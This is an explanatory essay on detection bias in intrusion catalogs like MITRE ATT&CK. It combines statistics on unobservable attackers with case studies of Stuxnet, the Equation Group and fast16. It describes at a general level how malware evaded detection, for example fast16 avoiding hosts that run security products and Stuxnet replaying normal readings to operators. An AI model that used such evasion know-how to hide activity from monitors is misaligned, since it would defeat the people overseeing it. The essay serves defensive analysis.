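# Detection bias in threat intelligence catalogs and its consequences for AI threat models

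## How an intrusion gets into a catalog

Threat intelligence is information about computer attackers, their tools and their methods that organizations use to plan their defenses. Much of it sits in intrusion catalogs, which are organized records of observed attacks. An attack enters a catalog only if someone notices it, works out what happened and tells other people, and some attacks are much more likely than others to get that far. Catalogs therefore overrepresent attackers who are easy to see relative to those who hide well, a distortion called detection bias. Defenders usually start from a catalog when they write a threat model, a statement of which adversaries a system must withstand, what those adversaries can do and what they want, so the bias carries over into the model. Researchers who build threat models of AI systems from observed misbehavior have a similar worry about what they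 failed to observe.

### Who keeps the record

Security vendors, which sell antivirus software and network monitoring, see attacks through the products on their customers' machines. Victims call in incident responders after a break-in, so these specialists see fewer cases in much more detail. Governments publish warnings, in the United States often through the civilian cyber-defense agency CISA, but withhold much more. Research labs sometimes help victims who can't afford a vendor. For example, the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto has examined spyware on the phones of journalists and dissidents.

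The simplest catalogs are archives of the reports these organizations publish. Group lists sort the reported activity by group name. Many of these groups are advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are well-resourced, often state-backed groups that seek long-term covert access. The term also covers their campaigns. Indicator feeds are streams of indicators of compromise, which are traces that reveal an intrusion, such as a domain name, a network address or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Security software can read a feed and block anything that matches an entry.

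The best-known catalog is MITRE ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of attacker techniques that the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, compiles from published reports of real intrusions. It grew out of exercises in which some MITRE staff imitated known attackers on a live part of the company network while others tried to detect them, according to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the project's own account of its methods. The first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20, released in October 2026, covers 182 groups, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns, and its section on ordinary corporate systems lists 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques. Each technique is a way of reaching a tactical goal, such as obtaining passwords, and its entry lists "procedures", the particular ways in which named groups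 or programs have carried it out. When MITRE (2026) set up an advisory council for the project in February, it described users ranging from small organizations to the largest American companies, so a bias in ATT&CK can affect a wide range of organizations.

### One intrusion, seven filters

Suppose that in March a group steals the password of an engineer at a mid-sized maker of turbine parts. The group logs in through the company's own remote-access service, finds the mail server, installs one small program there and copies out design documents every few weeks. Seven things have to happen before any of this is recorded in ATT&CK.

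To get into a catalog, an intrusion has to leave a trace. Somebody can find the program on the mail server because it is a file, but the logins look like an engineer working late. Strom and colleagues say of the technique they call Valid Accounts that a login on its own would rarely justify an alert, because people use accounts all day in any network. Attackers who bring bulky malware leave plenty of traces, while those who rely on stolen passwords and tools already present leave very little that looks out of place. A zero-day, a software flaw that someone exploits before its maker knows of it or has released a fix, also helps the intruder avoid detection, since nobody has written an alert for that flaw.

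Then the company has to keep the trace. Storage costs money, so this company deletes its login records after ninety days. If a burglar is in and out within a week, anyone who looks soon afterwards will find complete records. The turbine group stays for months, and by summer the record of how it got in is gone. Some intruders also delete logs themselves.

An intrusion can enter a catalog only after someone notices it. Sometimes that depends on a technician wondering why the mail server contacts an unfamiliar domain at night. Ransomware, by contrast, is obvious because it locks the victim's files and displays a demand for money. Past reports also affect what defenders notice. Strom and colleagues recall that the main measure of success in MITRE's early exercises was how well the defenders detected documented adversary behavior. Defenders who tune their alarms this way get better at finding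 attackers who resemble earlier ones. New methods can go undetected for years. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and the Equation Group, a highly skilled espionage group, both operated long before anyone described them.

An expert has to investigate the intrusion. Many companies would just wipe the server, but this one hires incident responders, who work with what remains: the program, the domain and ninety days of logins. They can tell what the group did over the winter but can only guess about the spring. Intrusions at small organizations that can't afford such help tend to drop out at this stage. So do intrusions that look like routine malware, because a busy administrator cleans them up without investigating who was responsible.

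The next step is attribution, which means assigning the intrusion to a particular group or state. This is easy when attackers reuse servers and code across victims. A group that sets up new servers and writes new code for each target, or uses only tools that everyone else uses, may never get a name. ATT&CK's editors can still cite unattributed activity in the description of a technique, but it adds nothing to any group's profile. Even when a group is named, companies may define it differently. The security company Mandiant calls one group APT28, while CrowdStrike calls it Fancy Bear and Microsoft calls it Forest Blizzard. Strom and colleagues warn that such definitions may overlap only partly, because each organization sees a different portion of a group's activity.

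Whoever discovers an intrusion has to publish a report before it can enter a catalog. According to Strom and colleagues, the vast majority of discovered incidents are never published. *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (Rahman and Williams, 2022) notes that companies are reluctant to share how a compromise happened and which defenses failed. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (Rahman, Basak and colleagues, 2024) observes that published reports usually concern high-profile targets such as governments, utilities and financial technology firms. Vendors also have commercial reasons for choosing some cases over others. Attacks on obscure victims who worry about legal exposure are therefore less likely to be cataloged.

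Last, an editor has to encode the report. According to Rahman and colleagues, the editor finds a passage on how the attackers carried out a technique, rephrases it as a procedure, cites the report, and attributes the procedure to the group or the malware. Strom and colleagues tell analysts to leave out any technique that the report does not state, unless the attack could not have happened any other way. If a report mentions web traffic to the attackers' server, for example, the analyst should not assume that it used the usual port for web traffic. MITRE also does not base its threat intelligence on leaked or classified material. These rules keep errors out, but if the responders write only that the group "moved to the mail server", the method of moving never reaches ATT&CK, and a later reader of the group's profile sees no sign that anything is missing.

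Detection probability is the chance that an attack of a given kind passes every one of these filters and ends up in the catalog. Because the chances multiply, moderate differences between attackers at each filter become large differences in how often their attacks are cataloged. If a noisy attack has a 90 percent chance of passing each of seven filters, it reaches the catalog about 48 percent of the time. If a quiet attack has a 50 percent chance at each, it reaches the catalog less than 1 percent of the time, roughly sixty times less often. These percentages are made up, and real filters are neither equal nor independent, but an attacker can be nearly absent from the catalog without being invisible at any single filter.

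### The survivors are the ones missing

Security practitioners like to explain this problem with a story about bombers in the Second World War. *Survivorship Bias in Threat Emulation*, a blog post from BC Security, a firm that imitates attackers to test defenses, retells it. Planners want to add armor where the returning aircraft have the most holes, but the planes hit elsewhere are the ones that never returned. This is survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that passed a filter. The post applies the story to PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows, which appears constantly in reports of attacks, though those reports cover only attackers who were caught.

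The comparison is useful, but the bias is reversed. The air force could inspect only the aircraft that survived, whereas a catalog contains only the intrusions that failed to stay hidden. If PowerShell appears often in reports, attackers may use it a great deal, or it may be one of the things that give them away, and a count of reports cannot distinguish between these explanations.

ATT&CK's entries on hiding are useful, but they come mostly from concealment that failed at least once. ATT&CK long had a tactic called Defense Evasion, which MITRE split into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026 (*Updates*, 2026). When Rahman and Williams counted techniques across the groups and malware in an earlier version, Defense Evasion was one of the two tactics from which attackers drew most. Those attackers put a lot of effort into hiding, but they were still found.

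BC Security infers that undetected attackers probably used different methods from those who were caught. Some surely did, but others may have used the same methods and been lucky in their victims. The turbine group began with an ordinary stolen password, and if the technician had been on vacation that week, it might still be reading the mail. The missing attackers are therefore probably a mix of the skilled and the lucky, and a defender would want to prepare differently for each. BC Security also concedes that many attackers do not care whether they are caught. Ransomware groups, for example, keep using a strain after well-prepared organizations have learned to detect it, because plenty of unprepared ones remain. The firm thinks that imitating known, reported threats is enough for many customers, especially those with less mature defenses. Detection bias is most harmful when the attacker's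 purpose depends on staying undetected, as in long-term espionage.

### Three distortions

The record goes wrong in three ways, which are useful to separate because different evidence is relevant to each and a catalog can do well on one and badly on another.

Some attackers are missing from catalogs altogether. The 182 groups in ATT&CK are only those whose names passed the filters, and more may exist. Strom and colleagues give two possible explanations for a field with almost no threat intelligence, which they suggest may include building automation systems. Either nobody collects and reports data there, or no adversaries operate there, and the catalog alone can't show which is true. Linux and Mac computers are a milder case. Strom and colleagues had far fewer reports of persistent attackers for them than for Windows, so they also accepted evidence from other kinds of attacker whose behavior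 seemed similar enough.

Even when an attack is recorded, some of its techniques may be missing from the record, as with the turbine group's way into the mail server. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* combined 22 public sources of statistics on how often attackers use each technique, and found that a third of all ATT&CK techniques and 85 percent of sub-techniques appeared in none of them during the study period. Detection bias doesn't account for all of these gaps. Attackers may have had no use for some techniques, and a source that names only the broad technique leaves out every sub-technique below it, a lack of specificity that Cyentia itself stresses. But the data don't justify a defender in assuming that an unreported technique is safe to ignore.

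ATT&CK partly corrects this second distortion. Its editors may include a technique that they believe attackers use, even if reports are lacking. They may also include a technique with no public or private evidence of real use if published research by red teams (testers who play the attacker) makes its adoption likely. This makes the list of techniques broader than the list of sightings, but it does not correct the group profiles or any count of how often a technique occurs, which people use to decide which adversary to prepare for first.

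Finally, the durations recorded in catalogs are too short. Dwell time is the time from an attacker's first access to the detection of the intrusion. It is one kind of detection lag, the time from any event to its recognition by someone able to record it. The turbine group got in during March and the technician noticed in February, a dwell time of eleven months. With ninety days of logs, the responders can confirm activity back to November, and if they report only what they can confirm, they omit the first eight months. Right truncation also shortens recorded durations, and it is harder to correct. It is the loss from a dataset of every case whose end, here detection, has not yet happened. A dataset of dwell times compiled in December would have left this intrusion out, and among intrusions that began in the same month, those with the longest dwell times are the last to appear.

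### What researchers who use ATT&CK concede

People who work with the data already know this. Rahman and Williams analyzed the techniques of 115 groups and 484 pieces of malware in ATT&CK, looking for techniques that tend to occur together. They state that attackers may have used other techniques that nobody detected or reported, so the dataset holds only a subset of what happened. They narrowed it further by excluding every group and program with fewer than three recorded techniques, which makes sense in a study of combinations but removes the least documented attackers.

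The 2024 study by Rahman and colleagues repeats the caveat almost word for word, and its results show why the caveat matters. The researchers analyzed 667 reports, published between 2008 and 2022, that ATT&CK cites as evidence. Just 19 of the 594 techniques then in the catalog account for 37.3 percent of the 10,370 technique mentions in those reports. The researchers conclude that the average APT attack is not very sophisticated and advise organizations to concentrate on the short list. They may be right, but the same concentration would also appear if attackers used a wide range of methods and defenders were good at recognizing a few. When the researchers tested their findings on 125 newer reports, 18 of the 19 techniques turned up again. This is decent evidence that reporting is stable over time, but it cannot settle whether the short list reflects what attackers do, because the newer reports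 had come through the same filters. Settling that would require ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what happened, and the researchers call for more of it.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research center within MITRE, worked with partners such as the security company Fortinet, the bank JP Morgan Chase and the telecoms firm Verizon to gather more than a million security events from 26 months and match them to ATT&CK techniques. Most of the events came straight from security tools, so they did not depend on anyone writing a public report or naming a culprit. But most had not been checked by hand, and two analysts could label the same event differently, one as the use of PowerShell and the other as the use of a valid account. The Center also points out that its data cover only the events that someone found, which may not be all the attacks that took place, and that a technique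 that seems to grow more common may only have become easier to detect. Collecting more events from the same sensors would not resolve that ambiguity.

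## Statistical theory: what a filtered record can and cannot reveal

A catalog cannot separate common attacks from easily detected ones, and some simple algebra, much of it from ecology, explains why. People report the trees and birds they happen to come across, so a map of sightings depends both on where a species lives and on where people go. Similarly, an intrusion catalog depends both on which attacks occur and on which ones defenders detect, with the added difficulty that attackers try to avoid detection.

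### Rates and detection probabilities

Suppose attacks of type i occur λᵢ times a year on average, and each has a probability pᵢ of entering the catalog. The catalog then gains an average of λᵢpᵢ records of that type a year. If the attacks occur independently of one another, the recorded ones form a thinned Poisson process, meaning a random series of events from which some have been removed at random.

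The thinning can be severe even when the subjects aren't trying to avoid detection. In *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models*, Fithian, Elith and colleagues (2014) fitted a model of this kind to 36 species of eucalypt in southeastern Australia. They estimated that a given tree's chance of appearing in casual records was about 3 in 1,000 near Sydney and 3 in 10 million in rugged inland country, a 10,000-fold difference.

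The share of the catalog that belongs to type i is its own records divided by everyone's:

recorded share of type i = λᵢpᵢ ÷ (λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + …)

If attacks of type i occur at rate λᵢ, that type's true share of all attacks is λᵢ ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂ + …). Every type's share of the catalog matches its true share only if all types have the same detection probability. A catalog that misses 99 percent of attacks can still give the right proportions, as long as it misses 99 percent of each type.

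In a hypothetical year with 900 ordinary intrusions and 100 by capable attackers, half of the ordinary intrusions and one in fifty of the others reach the catalog.

| Type | Attacks | Detection probability | Records | Share of attacks | Share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 50% | 450 | 90% | 99.56% |
| Capable | 100 | 2% | 2 | 10% | 0.44% |

Capable attackers carry out a tenth of the intrusions but account for less than half a percent of the records, which understates their share by a factor of about 23. That factor is the overall detection rate, 45.2 percent, divided by the detection rate for capable attackers, 2 percent. Chance can distort a single year's records further. If capable attackers averaged two records a year, about one year in seven would have none.

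### Rare attackers or hidden ones

An analyst who has only the catalog sees 450 records of intrusions by other attackers and 2 by capable attackers. We would expect 2 records from 100 attacks with a 2 percent chance of detection, from 4 attacks with a 50 percent chance, or from 1,000 attacks with a 0.2 percent chance. If there were only 4 attacks, capable attackers really would be responsible for only 0.44 percent of intrusions, and the catalog would show their share accurately.

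No statistical technique can distinguish between these explanations from the counts alone. In a Poisson model, the probability of seeing n records is e^(−λp) × (λp)ⁿ ÷ n!. Because λ and p appear only as a product, different values with the same product predict exactly the same data, and statisticians call the two quantities not identifiable. Mottier, Lang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about maps of animal sightings in *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability*. Fithian and colleagues give the example of two forests, one with twice as many trees as the other but half the chance of anyone reporting each tree. The records from the two forests have the same distribution, "no matter how much data we collect". Records do give a minimum number of attacks, since two records require at least two attacks, but no maximum.

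Ecologists have looked for ways around this. Detection often varies with something measurable, such as distance from a road, and for intrusions one could use the victim's spending on monitoring. An analyst can then assume that the detection probability follows a logistic curve, which starts low, climbs and flattens near 100 percent, while the true rate follows a different kind of curve. Mottier and colleagues prove that in a simple case these assumptions are enough to recover both the detection probability and the true rate. Roughly, the analyst can tell from the flattening how high the detection probability has climbed. But when detection is poor everywhere, the analyst sees only the bottom of the logistic curve, which looks almost exactly like an exponential curve, and the two quantities become hard to separate again.

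They tested how severe this problem is by simulating species with detection probabilities of about 3 percent in an average place and never above 35 percent, then trying to recover the true values from up to 20 years of sightings. When they estimated each year's baseline detection separately, some estimates were off by more than 100 percent on average, and the 95 percent intervals for the baselines contained the true value less than half the time. Assuming that baselines were similar across years improved the estimates considerably, with most of the gain in the first five to ten years, but the baselines remained much harder to estimate than the effects of terrain or observer numbers.

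Other ecologists are more optimistic. *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods* (2015) argues that data from a single round of observation can be corrected for imperfect detection, provided the formula for detection meets a certain mathematical condition. Critics had shown that the method recovers only relative changes in abundance with two common formulas, and the paper replies that those formulas fail the condition. Both sides can be right about the mathematics, but the result still depends on choosing the right formula. An analyst of intrusions has little independent reason to prefer one formula to another, especially for attackers who are seldom detected.

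A further difficulty arises when the same conditions attract both the observers and the observed. Most people in southeastern Australia live near the coast, and many aspects of the climate also vary with distance from the coast. Fithian and colleagues found that this made it very hard to tell from casual records whether a species preferred the coastal climate or just had more people nearby to report it. Intrusion analysts face the same problem with banks and government ministries, which attract capable attackers and can also afford good monitoring.

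### How Wald inferred the missing aircraft

The mathematician Abraham Wald solved a similar problem in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) because he knew more about the missing cases than a reader of a catalog does. The work consists of eight memoranda he wrote during the Second World War for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. The Center for Naval Analyses published them in 1980, after analysts had already used his method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

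The familiar story of the bombers, in which Wald corrects the officers' plan for the armor, is less well documented. The mathematician Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for its best parts. He later added a recollection by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) also quotes this recollection. The last memorandum suggests using its results as guides for placing armor, although Casselman writes that Wald gave no advice on what the military should do.

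Wald started with the number of planes that took part in combat and the number of hits on each plane that returned. In one of his invented examples, 400 planes go out. Of these, 320 return with no hits, 32 with one, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. That makes 380, so 20 are missing.

Let q be the chance that a plane survives a hit. If 32 planes returned with one hit, then about 32 ÷ q planes must have taken exactly one hit, because only a fraction q of them made it home. Similarly, about 20 ÷ q² planes must have taken two. Wald assumed that only enemy fire brought planes down, so the 80 planes that did not return untouched must all have taken at least one hit. Therefore

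32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

and q comes out at 0.851. About 38 planes took a single hit and 6 of them never came back. Of the 28 that took two hits, 8 were lost. Wald had estimated the damage to aircraft that nobody could inspect.

This answer depends on every hit being equally dangerous, however many came before. In later memoranda, Wald allowed successive hits to become more dangerous and obtained a range for the survival probabilities. In one example, the chance of surviving a first hit lay between 0.844 and 0.974.

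Wald needed still more information to find out which parts of a plane were most vulnerable. He imagined a fleet of planes, each with two areas, that returned with hits on only one of them. The enemy may never have hit the other area, or every plane hit there may have gone down. He pointed out that one cannot tell which from the returning planes alone. As with λ and p, the number of holes in each area depends on how often shots land there multiplied by how often the plane survives them.

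Wald proposed estimating the first of these quantities separately, from the known spread of the enemy's guns or by firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they landed. In his worked example, he used the area of each part. The engines made up 26.9 percent of the plane's surface but had only 19.3 percent of the holes in returning planes. He divided the second figure by the first, multiplied by the overall survival rate of 0.85, and found that a plane had a 61 percent chance of surviving a hit on an engine. For the fuselage, which had a larger share of the holes than of the surface area, the chance was 95 percent.

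An air force that sends out 400 planes knows how many it sent and notices when 20 fail to return. The compilers of a threat intelligence catalog know neither how many intrusions were attempted nor how many are missing from the catalog, because a network with an undetected intruder looks the same as one with no intruder.

Even an analyst who knew the total number of intrusions could not tell from the catalog how many were by capable attackers. If 1,000 intrusions took place in the year described above, then 450 ÷ p₁ + 2 ÷ p₂ = 1,000, where p₁ and p₂ are the detection probabilities for ordinary and capable attackers. This one equation cannot determine both unknowns. Wald faced the same difficulty and resolved it by assuming that every hit had the same effect, but there is no comparable reason to link the detection of ransomware to the detection of spies. If a separate source correctly put p₁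 at 50 percent, the analyst could subtract 900 ordinary intrusions and conclude that 100 were by capable attackers. But a small error in p₁ would greatly change that estimate, which would fall to about 22 if the source gave 46 percent instead.

### False correlations among recorded attackers

Selection can also make two traits look related when they are not. Joseph Berkson described this effect in the 1940s. *Why entanglement?* (2022), a quantum physics paper, simplifies his example to a hospital ward whose patients all have one of two rare viruses. A patient on this ward who does not have virus A must have virus B, so someone who looked only at the ward's records might think that avoiding one virus leads to infection with the other. *W as the Edge of a Wedge* (2024) uses the example of a college that admits students for either academic or athletic excellence. The two talents are negatively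 correlated among its students, even if they are unrelated among applicants.

Statisticians call this collider bias because two causes meet in the event that determines who enters the sample. *Retrieving the Baby* (2026) classifies the survivorship bias in the bomber story as a type of collider bias. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats Berkson's case as a warning for any study of a group filtered by a selection rule. That includes studies of the groups in an intrusion catalog.

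Suppose that half of all attackers are careless and half are ambitious, in the sense of going after large hauls from prominent victims, and that the two traits have nothing to do with each other. Carelessness gives an attacker away 40 percent of the time, and so does ambition. An attacker with both traits has two independent ways to get caught, for a total of 64 percent, and an attacker with neither gets caught 2 percent of the time. With 1,000 attacks the catalog would look like this:

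| Attackers | Attacks | Detection probability | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, modest aims | 250 | 2% | 5 |
| Careful, ambitious | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| Careless, modest aims | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| Careless, ambitious | 250 | 64% | 160 |

In these records, 95 percent of the careful attackers are ambitious, compared with 62 percent of the careless ones. The true figure is 50 percent for both groups. The catalog omits 245 careful attacks with modest aims, for which a small company is a plausible victim. A small company that read the catalog might therefore wrongly conclude that careful attackers are interested only in bigger targets and that it needs to prepare only for careless ones.

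Selection does not always create a false correlation. If carelessness affected only whether a technician noticed the intrusion, and ambition affected only whether a vendor published it, the two probabilities would multiply and the recorded attackers would show no false correlation. Selection can also hide a real correlation, and *W as the Edge of a Wedge* mentions a case that the economist Pigou described in 1911. So an analyst has to know how the filters work before deciding whether a pattern among recorded attackers is real.

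### When attackers choose to be missing

Whether an analyst can repair a gap in the data depends on why the gap exists. Statisticians describe data as missing at random when the chance that something is missing depends only on things the analyst can observe. Suppose detection depends only on the victim's country, because some countries have few incident responders. The catalog will contain too few attacks on victims in those countries, but capable and ordinary attackers will appear in the right proportions within each country, so an analyst can still compare them there.

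Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. A capable attacker who deletes logs, avoids known malware and stays away from well-monitored machines is missing from the catalog because of the skill the analyst wants to measure. Grouping the records by country, industry or company size does not remove this bias, because skilled attackers are still the most likely to be absent from each group.

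One of ecologists' best corrections for biased records fails when applied to threat intelligence. Fithian and colleagues assume that the bias in casual records comes mainly from how observers behave. If people report one species five times too often near Sydney, they probably over-report other species there to a similar degree, so well-surveyed species can help correct the records of poorly surveyed ones. Fithian and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealization, but it is reasonable for trees. An analyst who used ransomware to estimate how closely different industries watch their networks, and then applied the estimates to espionage, would be assuming that the same sensors detect spies and extortionists equally well, even though spies work hard to avoid detection.

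Attackers can also respond to the observers. When a vendor publishes a way to detect a program, attackers using it may switch to another, so the detection probability falls for the groups that read the report. A company that installs more sensors may catch more intruders, or it may lead the most skilled ones to enter through a supplier with fewer sensors. In the second case, the company's records would improve, but the probability of detecting those attackers would stay low.

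*Nondetection sampling bias in marked presence-only data* (2013), a study of whooping crane sightings, treats unseen animals as missing data. It concludes that correcting for them requires estimates of detection probability from another source, because the sightings contain no information about how detection works. Researchers can get such estimates for cranes by watching the birds, but they are harder to get for attackers who are trying to avoid detection.

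Collecting more of the same records reduces sampling error, the variation due to chance, but does not reduce the bias. In the example with 900 ordinary and 100 capable attacks a year, one year gives 2 records of capable attackers, with a typical error of about 1.4. A century under the same conditions gives 200, with a typical error of about 14. The estimate of their share becomes far more precise, but it converges on 0.44 percent, while the true share is 10 percent. Wald also separated the two problems in his memoranda. He first assumed an unlimited number of planes, which eliminated sampling error, and showed that even then no one could tell from the returning planes where the hits had landed. He dealt with sampling error afterward.

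### Information from outside the catalog

To separate λᵢ from pᵢ, an analyst needs to know about some attacks regardless of whether anyone detected them. The most direct way is to stage them. Suppose a red team carries out 50 attacks in the style of a capable group and the defenders notice none. The chance of noticing such an attack is then probably below 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and later filters such as publication can only lower the chance that it reaches the catalog. The 2 records in the example would then imply more than 30 real attacks, ignoring chance variation in the records. A fairly small test would therefore be strong evidence against the explanation with only 4 attacks, provided the red team hides as well as the real group does.

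An attacker's own list of operations would be even better. An analyst could measure the detection probability for that attacker directly, without imitating anyone, by checking what fraction of the listed operations appear in the catalog. But attackers whose lists become public may be unusually bad at keeping secrets.

Ecologists rely most on planned surveys, in which they visit chosen sites and count what is there. The equivalent in threat intelligence would be a thorough search of randomly chosen networks, whether or not anything had looked wrong. Fithian and colleagues observe that a small amount of unbiased data "can go a long way" when researchers cannot use casual records to separate real patterns from biased ones. Such a search would still miss intruders the searchers did not know how to find, so it would give only a minimum count of intrusions.

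A second catalog helps if it has different blind spots. *Capitalising on Opportunistic Data for Monitoring Species Relative Abundances* (2014) describes a model in which each species has its own detection probability in each dataset, and the same model would suit a vendor and a government agency that watch different networks. The overlap between two catalogs can also be used to estimate how many attacks are missing from both, a method called capture-recapture, but the estimate is biased if attackers who evade one catalog also tend to evade the other. Late discoveries show some of what earlier catalogs missed, although they are subject to right truncation, meaning that attacks not yet discovered are still absent from the record.

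## Case reports: operations discovered years after they began

When an old operation is discovered, researchers can check what the catalogs contained while it was running. Stuxnet, the Equation Group and fast16 are three of the best-known cases, and all three went undescribed for years. Researchers found Stuxnet because the worm spread too far, the Equation Group because they examined a computer that many other groups had also infected, and fast16 because of a leak.

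How long an operation stayed hidden depends on which events mark its start and its discovery. Attackers may register a domain long before they use it, or compile a program and never deploy it. A copy of a program may also sit in a public archive for years before anyone understands it.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. According to Kim Zetter's Zero Day article *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the United States and Israel created Stuxnet. The developers registered the domains for its control servers in November 2005, tested the sabotage in the United States in early 2006 and updated the code that May. In the fall of 2007, a Dutch mole installed Stuxnet on machines in Iran. The Chinese security firm Antiy, in *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also dates the installation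 to 2007 but puts the first known attack in 2008.

A centrifuge spins uranium gas at supersonic speed to separate its isotopes. Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day* describes how an early version of Stuxnet manipulated valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges, which damaged both the machines and the enrichment process. Another version made them spin too fast. Stuxnet also recorded the control system's normal operation and displayed the recording to the operators during the sabotage. According to NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*, it reportedly destroyed a fifth of the centrifuges Iran was using. The engineers knew that centrifuges were failing but not that anyone was attacking them, because the damage came gradually and the screens looked normal.

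Stuxnet was exposed because it spread. Later versions were worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, and they reached computers outside Natanz and crashed some of them. VirusBlokAda, a small security firm in Belarus, detected Stuxnet in June 2010.

No catalog had described Stuxnet before VirusBlokAda found it in 2010. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the American security company SentinelOne, told NPR that before 2010 people at antivirus conferences discussed such state operations mainly as a theoretical possibility. Yet someone had submitted a copy of an older version to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, more than two years before VirusBlokAda's discovery. Researchers overlooked that version in 2010, and nobody recognized the submitted copy for over five years. The American security company Symantec described the older version in *Stuxnet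 0.5* (2013).

Stuxnet 0.5 was the version that attacked the valves. It spread only through project files for the Siemens software that engineers used to program the plant's controllers, so it was much less likely to escape than the later versions. Researchers therefore cataloged the later versions first and found version 0.5 afterward, when they knew what to look for. If the developers had stopped at version 0.5, the operation might have stayed hidden much longer.

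### The Equation Group

The Russian security company Kaspersky revealed the Equation Group in February 2015. Antiy reports Kaspersky's view that the group began deploying a program called EquationLaser as early as 2001. In its own research, Antiy dates the group's first observed activity to 2002 but allows that there may be earlier variants nobody has found. EquationLaser ran on Windows 9x, the family that includes Windows 95 and 98. This fits an early date, because attackers would have had little reason to write for those systems once most users had replaced them.

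Kaspersky also used domain registrations to date the Equation Group's activity. One of the oldest samples, from 2002, contacted a server whose domain was registered in August 2001, and some of the group's other domains were registered as early as 1996. Registrations are weaker evidence than working malware, since a group can acquire a domain that someone else registered years before. Activity from about 2001 is therefore fairly well supported, but activity from 1996 is only a possibility. Antiy identifies the Equation Group with Tailored Access Operations, a hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Antiy says was founded in 1998. Even if this is correct, a unit's founding date does not show when it first used a particular program.

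The group specialized in long-term covert access. Antiy credits it with tools for Windows, Linux, Solaris, macOS and iOS, a range few attackers can match.

Kaspersky found the Equation Group through a computer in the Middle East that its analysts nicknamed the "Magnet of Threats". The machine was infected with Regin, an espionage platform the analysts were studying, and with malware from several other advanced groups, including Turla and Careto. The analysts also found a module that belonged to none of them, and investigating it led them to the Equation Group's tools.

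The analysts were examining that computer because of someone else's malware, and might not have noticed the module on a machine with no other intruders. A victim of interest only to the Equation Group would therefore have been less likely to come to anyone's attention than one targeted by several capable groups. Careful attackers know that sharing a machine with other intruders is risky. An NSA tool that later leaked warned its operators to pull back when they found certain other groups' malware on a target.

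By early 2015, catalogs already covered Regin, Turla and Careto. A defender could have used those entries to prepare sensibly for all three and still not known that a fourth intruder was on the same machine.

### fast16

In April 2026, SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research team, published *fast16*, an analysis of a sabotage program that nobody had publicly described before. Timestamps in the program's files show that its developers compiled a small reporting module on June 6, 2005, a driver called fast16.sys on July 19, and the main program, svcmgmt.exe, on August 30.

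The main program looks like an ordinary Windows service. It contains encrypted instructions in Lua, a lightweight scripting language, and can copy itself to other computers on the network and install the driver. The driver loads at startup and runs in the core of Windows. When Windows reads another program from disk, the driver can alter that program's instructions as they load into memory. It checks only programs built with Intel's compiler and changes only code that matches patterns in a list of 101 rules.

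SentinelLABS saw that some of these changes corrupted precise calculations, but could not determine exactly which calculations the attackers wanted to corrupt. When it ran the patterns against a large collection of software from the period, fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. The strongest matches included three engineering packages: LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, which is used for structural design; and MOHID, which models water movement.

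Days later, Reversemode's independent analysis, *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, worked out how the code distorts a simulation. Once the simulation has progressed far enough, the code leaves values below a threshold unchanged, reduces higher ones linearly, and replaces those above a second threshold with a fixed value. The code contains reference numbers such as 48 and 60, but the analysis could not establish what quantities they represented.

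They were densities, according to Symantec's *Fast16*, published in May 2026. Symantec confirmed that LS-DYNA and a similar package called AUTODYN were targets, and concluded that the developers wanted to disrupt simulations of a nuclear weapon in which high explosives compress a uranium core. Two of the three tampering methods start only when the simulated material passes 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uranium metal normally has a density of about 19 and reaches 30 only under the shock of such an implosion. One of these two methods then lowers the pressure values along a line that would reach 1 percent of the true value at a density of 60. At 33, a density Symantec used in its tests, a straight line would give about 90 percent of the true value.

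An engineer would probably conclude that the explosives had not squeezed the core hard enough. According to Zero Day, the aim was to make the engineers think their tests were failing, so that they would waste time on a problem that did not exist. Repeating the simulation on a second computer on the same network would not expose the error if fast16 had already spread there.

### How fast16 avoided the machines that could have recorded it

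Before installing itself or spreading, fast16 searched Windows for traces of 18 security products, most of them firewalls, and stopped if it found any. The list included products from Symantec, McAfee, Trend Micro, F-Secure and Kaspersky, companies whose sensors and analysts supply data to intrusion catalogs. SentinelLABS infers that the attackers listed the products they expected to find on their targets' networks. An operator could override the check, presumably for a machine valuable enough to justify the risk.

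The program fast16 avoided computers running security products from a list of vendors. Because vendors see attacks mainly through their own products, this nearly eliminated one of the main ways attacks are discovered. In 2005, a vendor on the list could have searched a million customers' machines, found no infections and concluded that fast16 did not exist, even if it was on thousands of other computers. Having more customers would not have helped, because fast16 would have avoided their machines too.

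Other parts of the design reduced the chance of discovery. Symantec found that fast16 spread only to addresses within the local network, so it was far less likely than Stuxnet to reach unrelated computers. It copied itself using Windows' own file-sharing and remote-service features, which made its traffic resemble ordinary administration. It also gave its files the same dates as genuine Windows files, so an administrator who sorted a folder by date would not have seen anything new.

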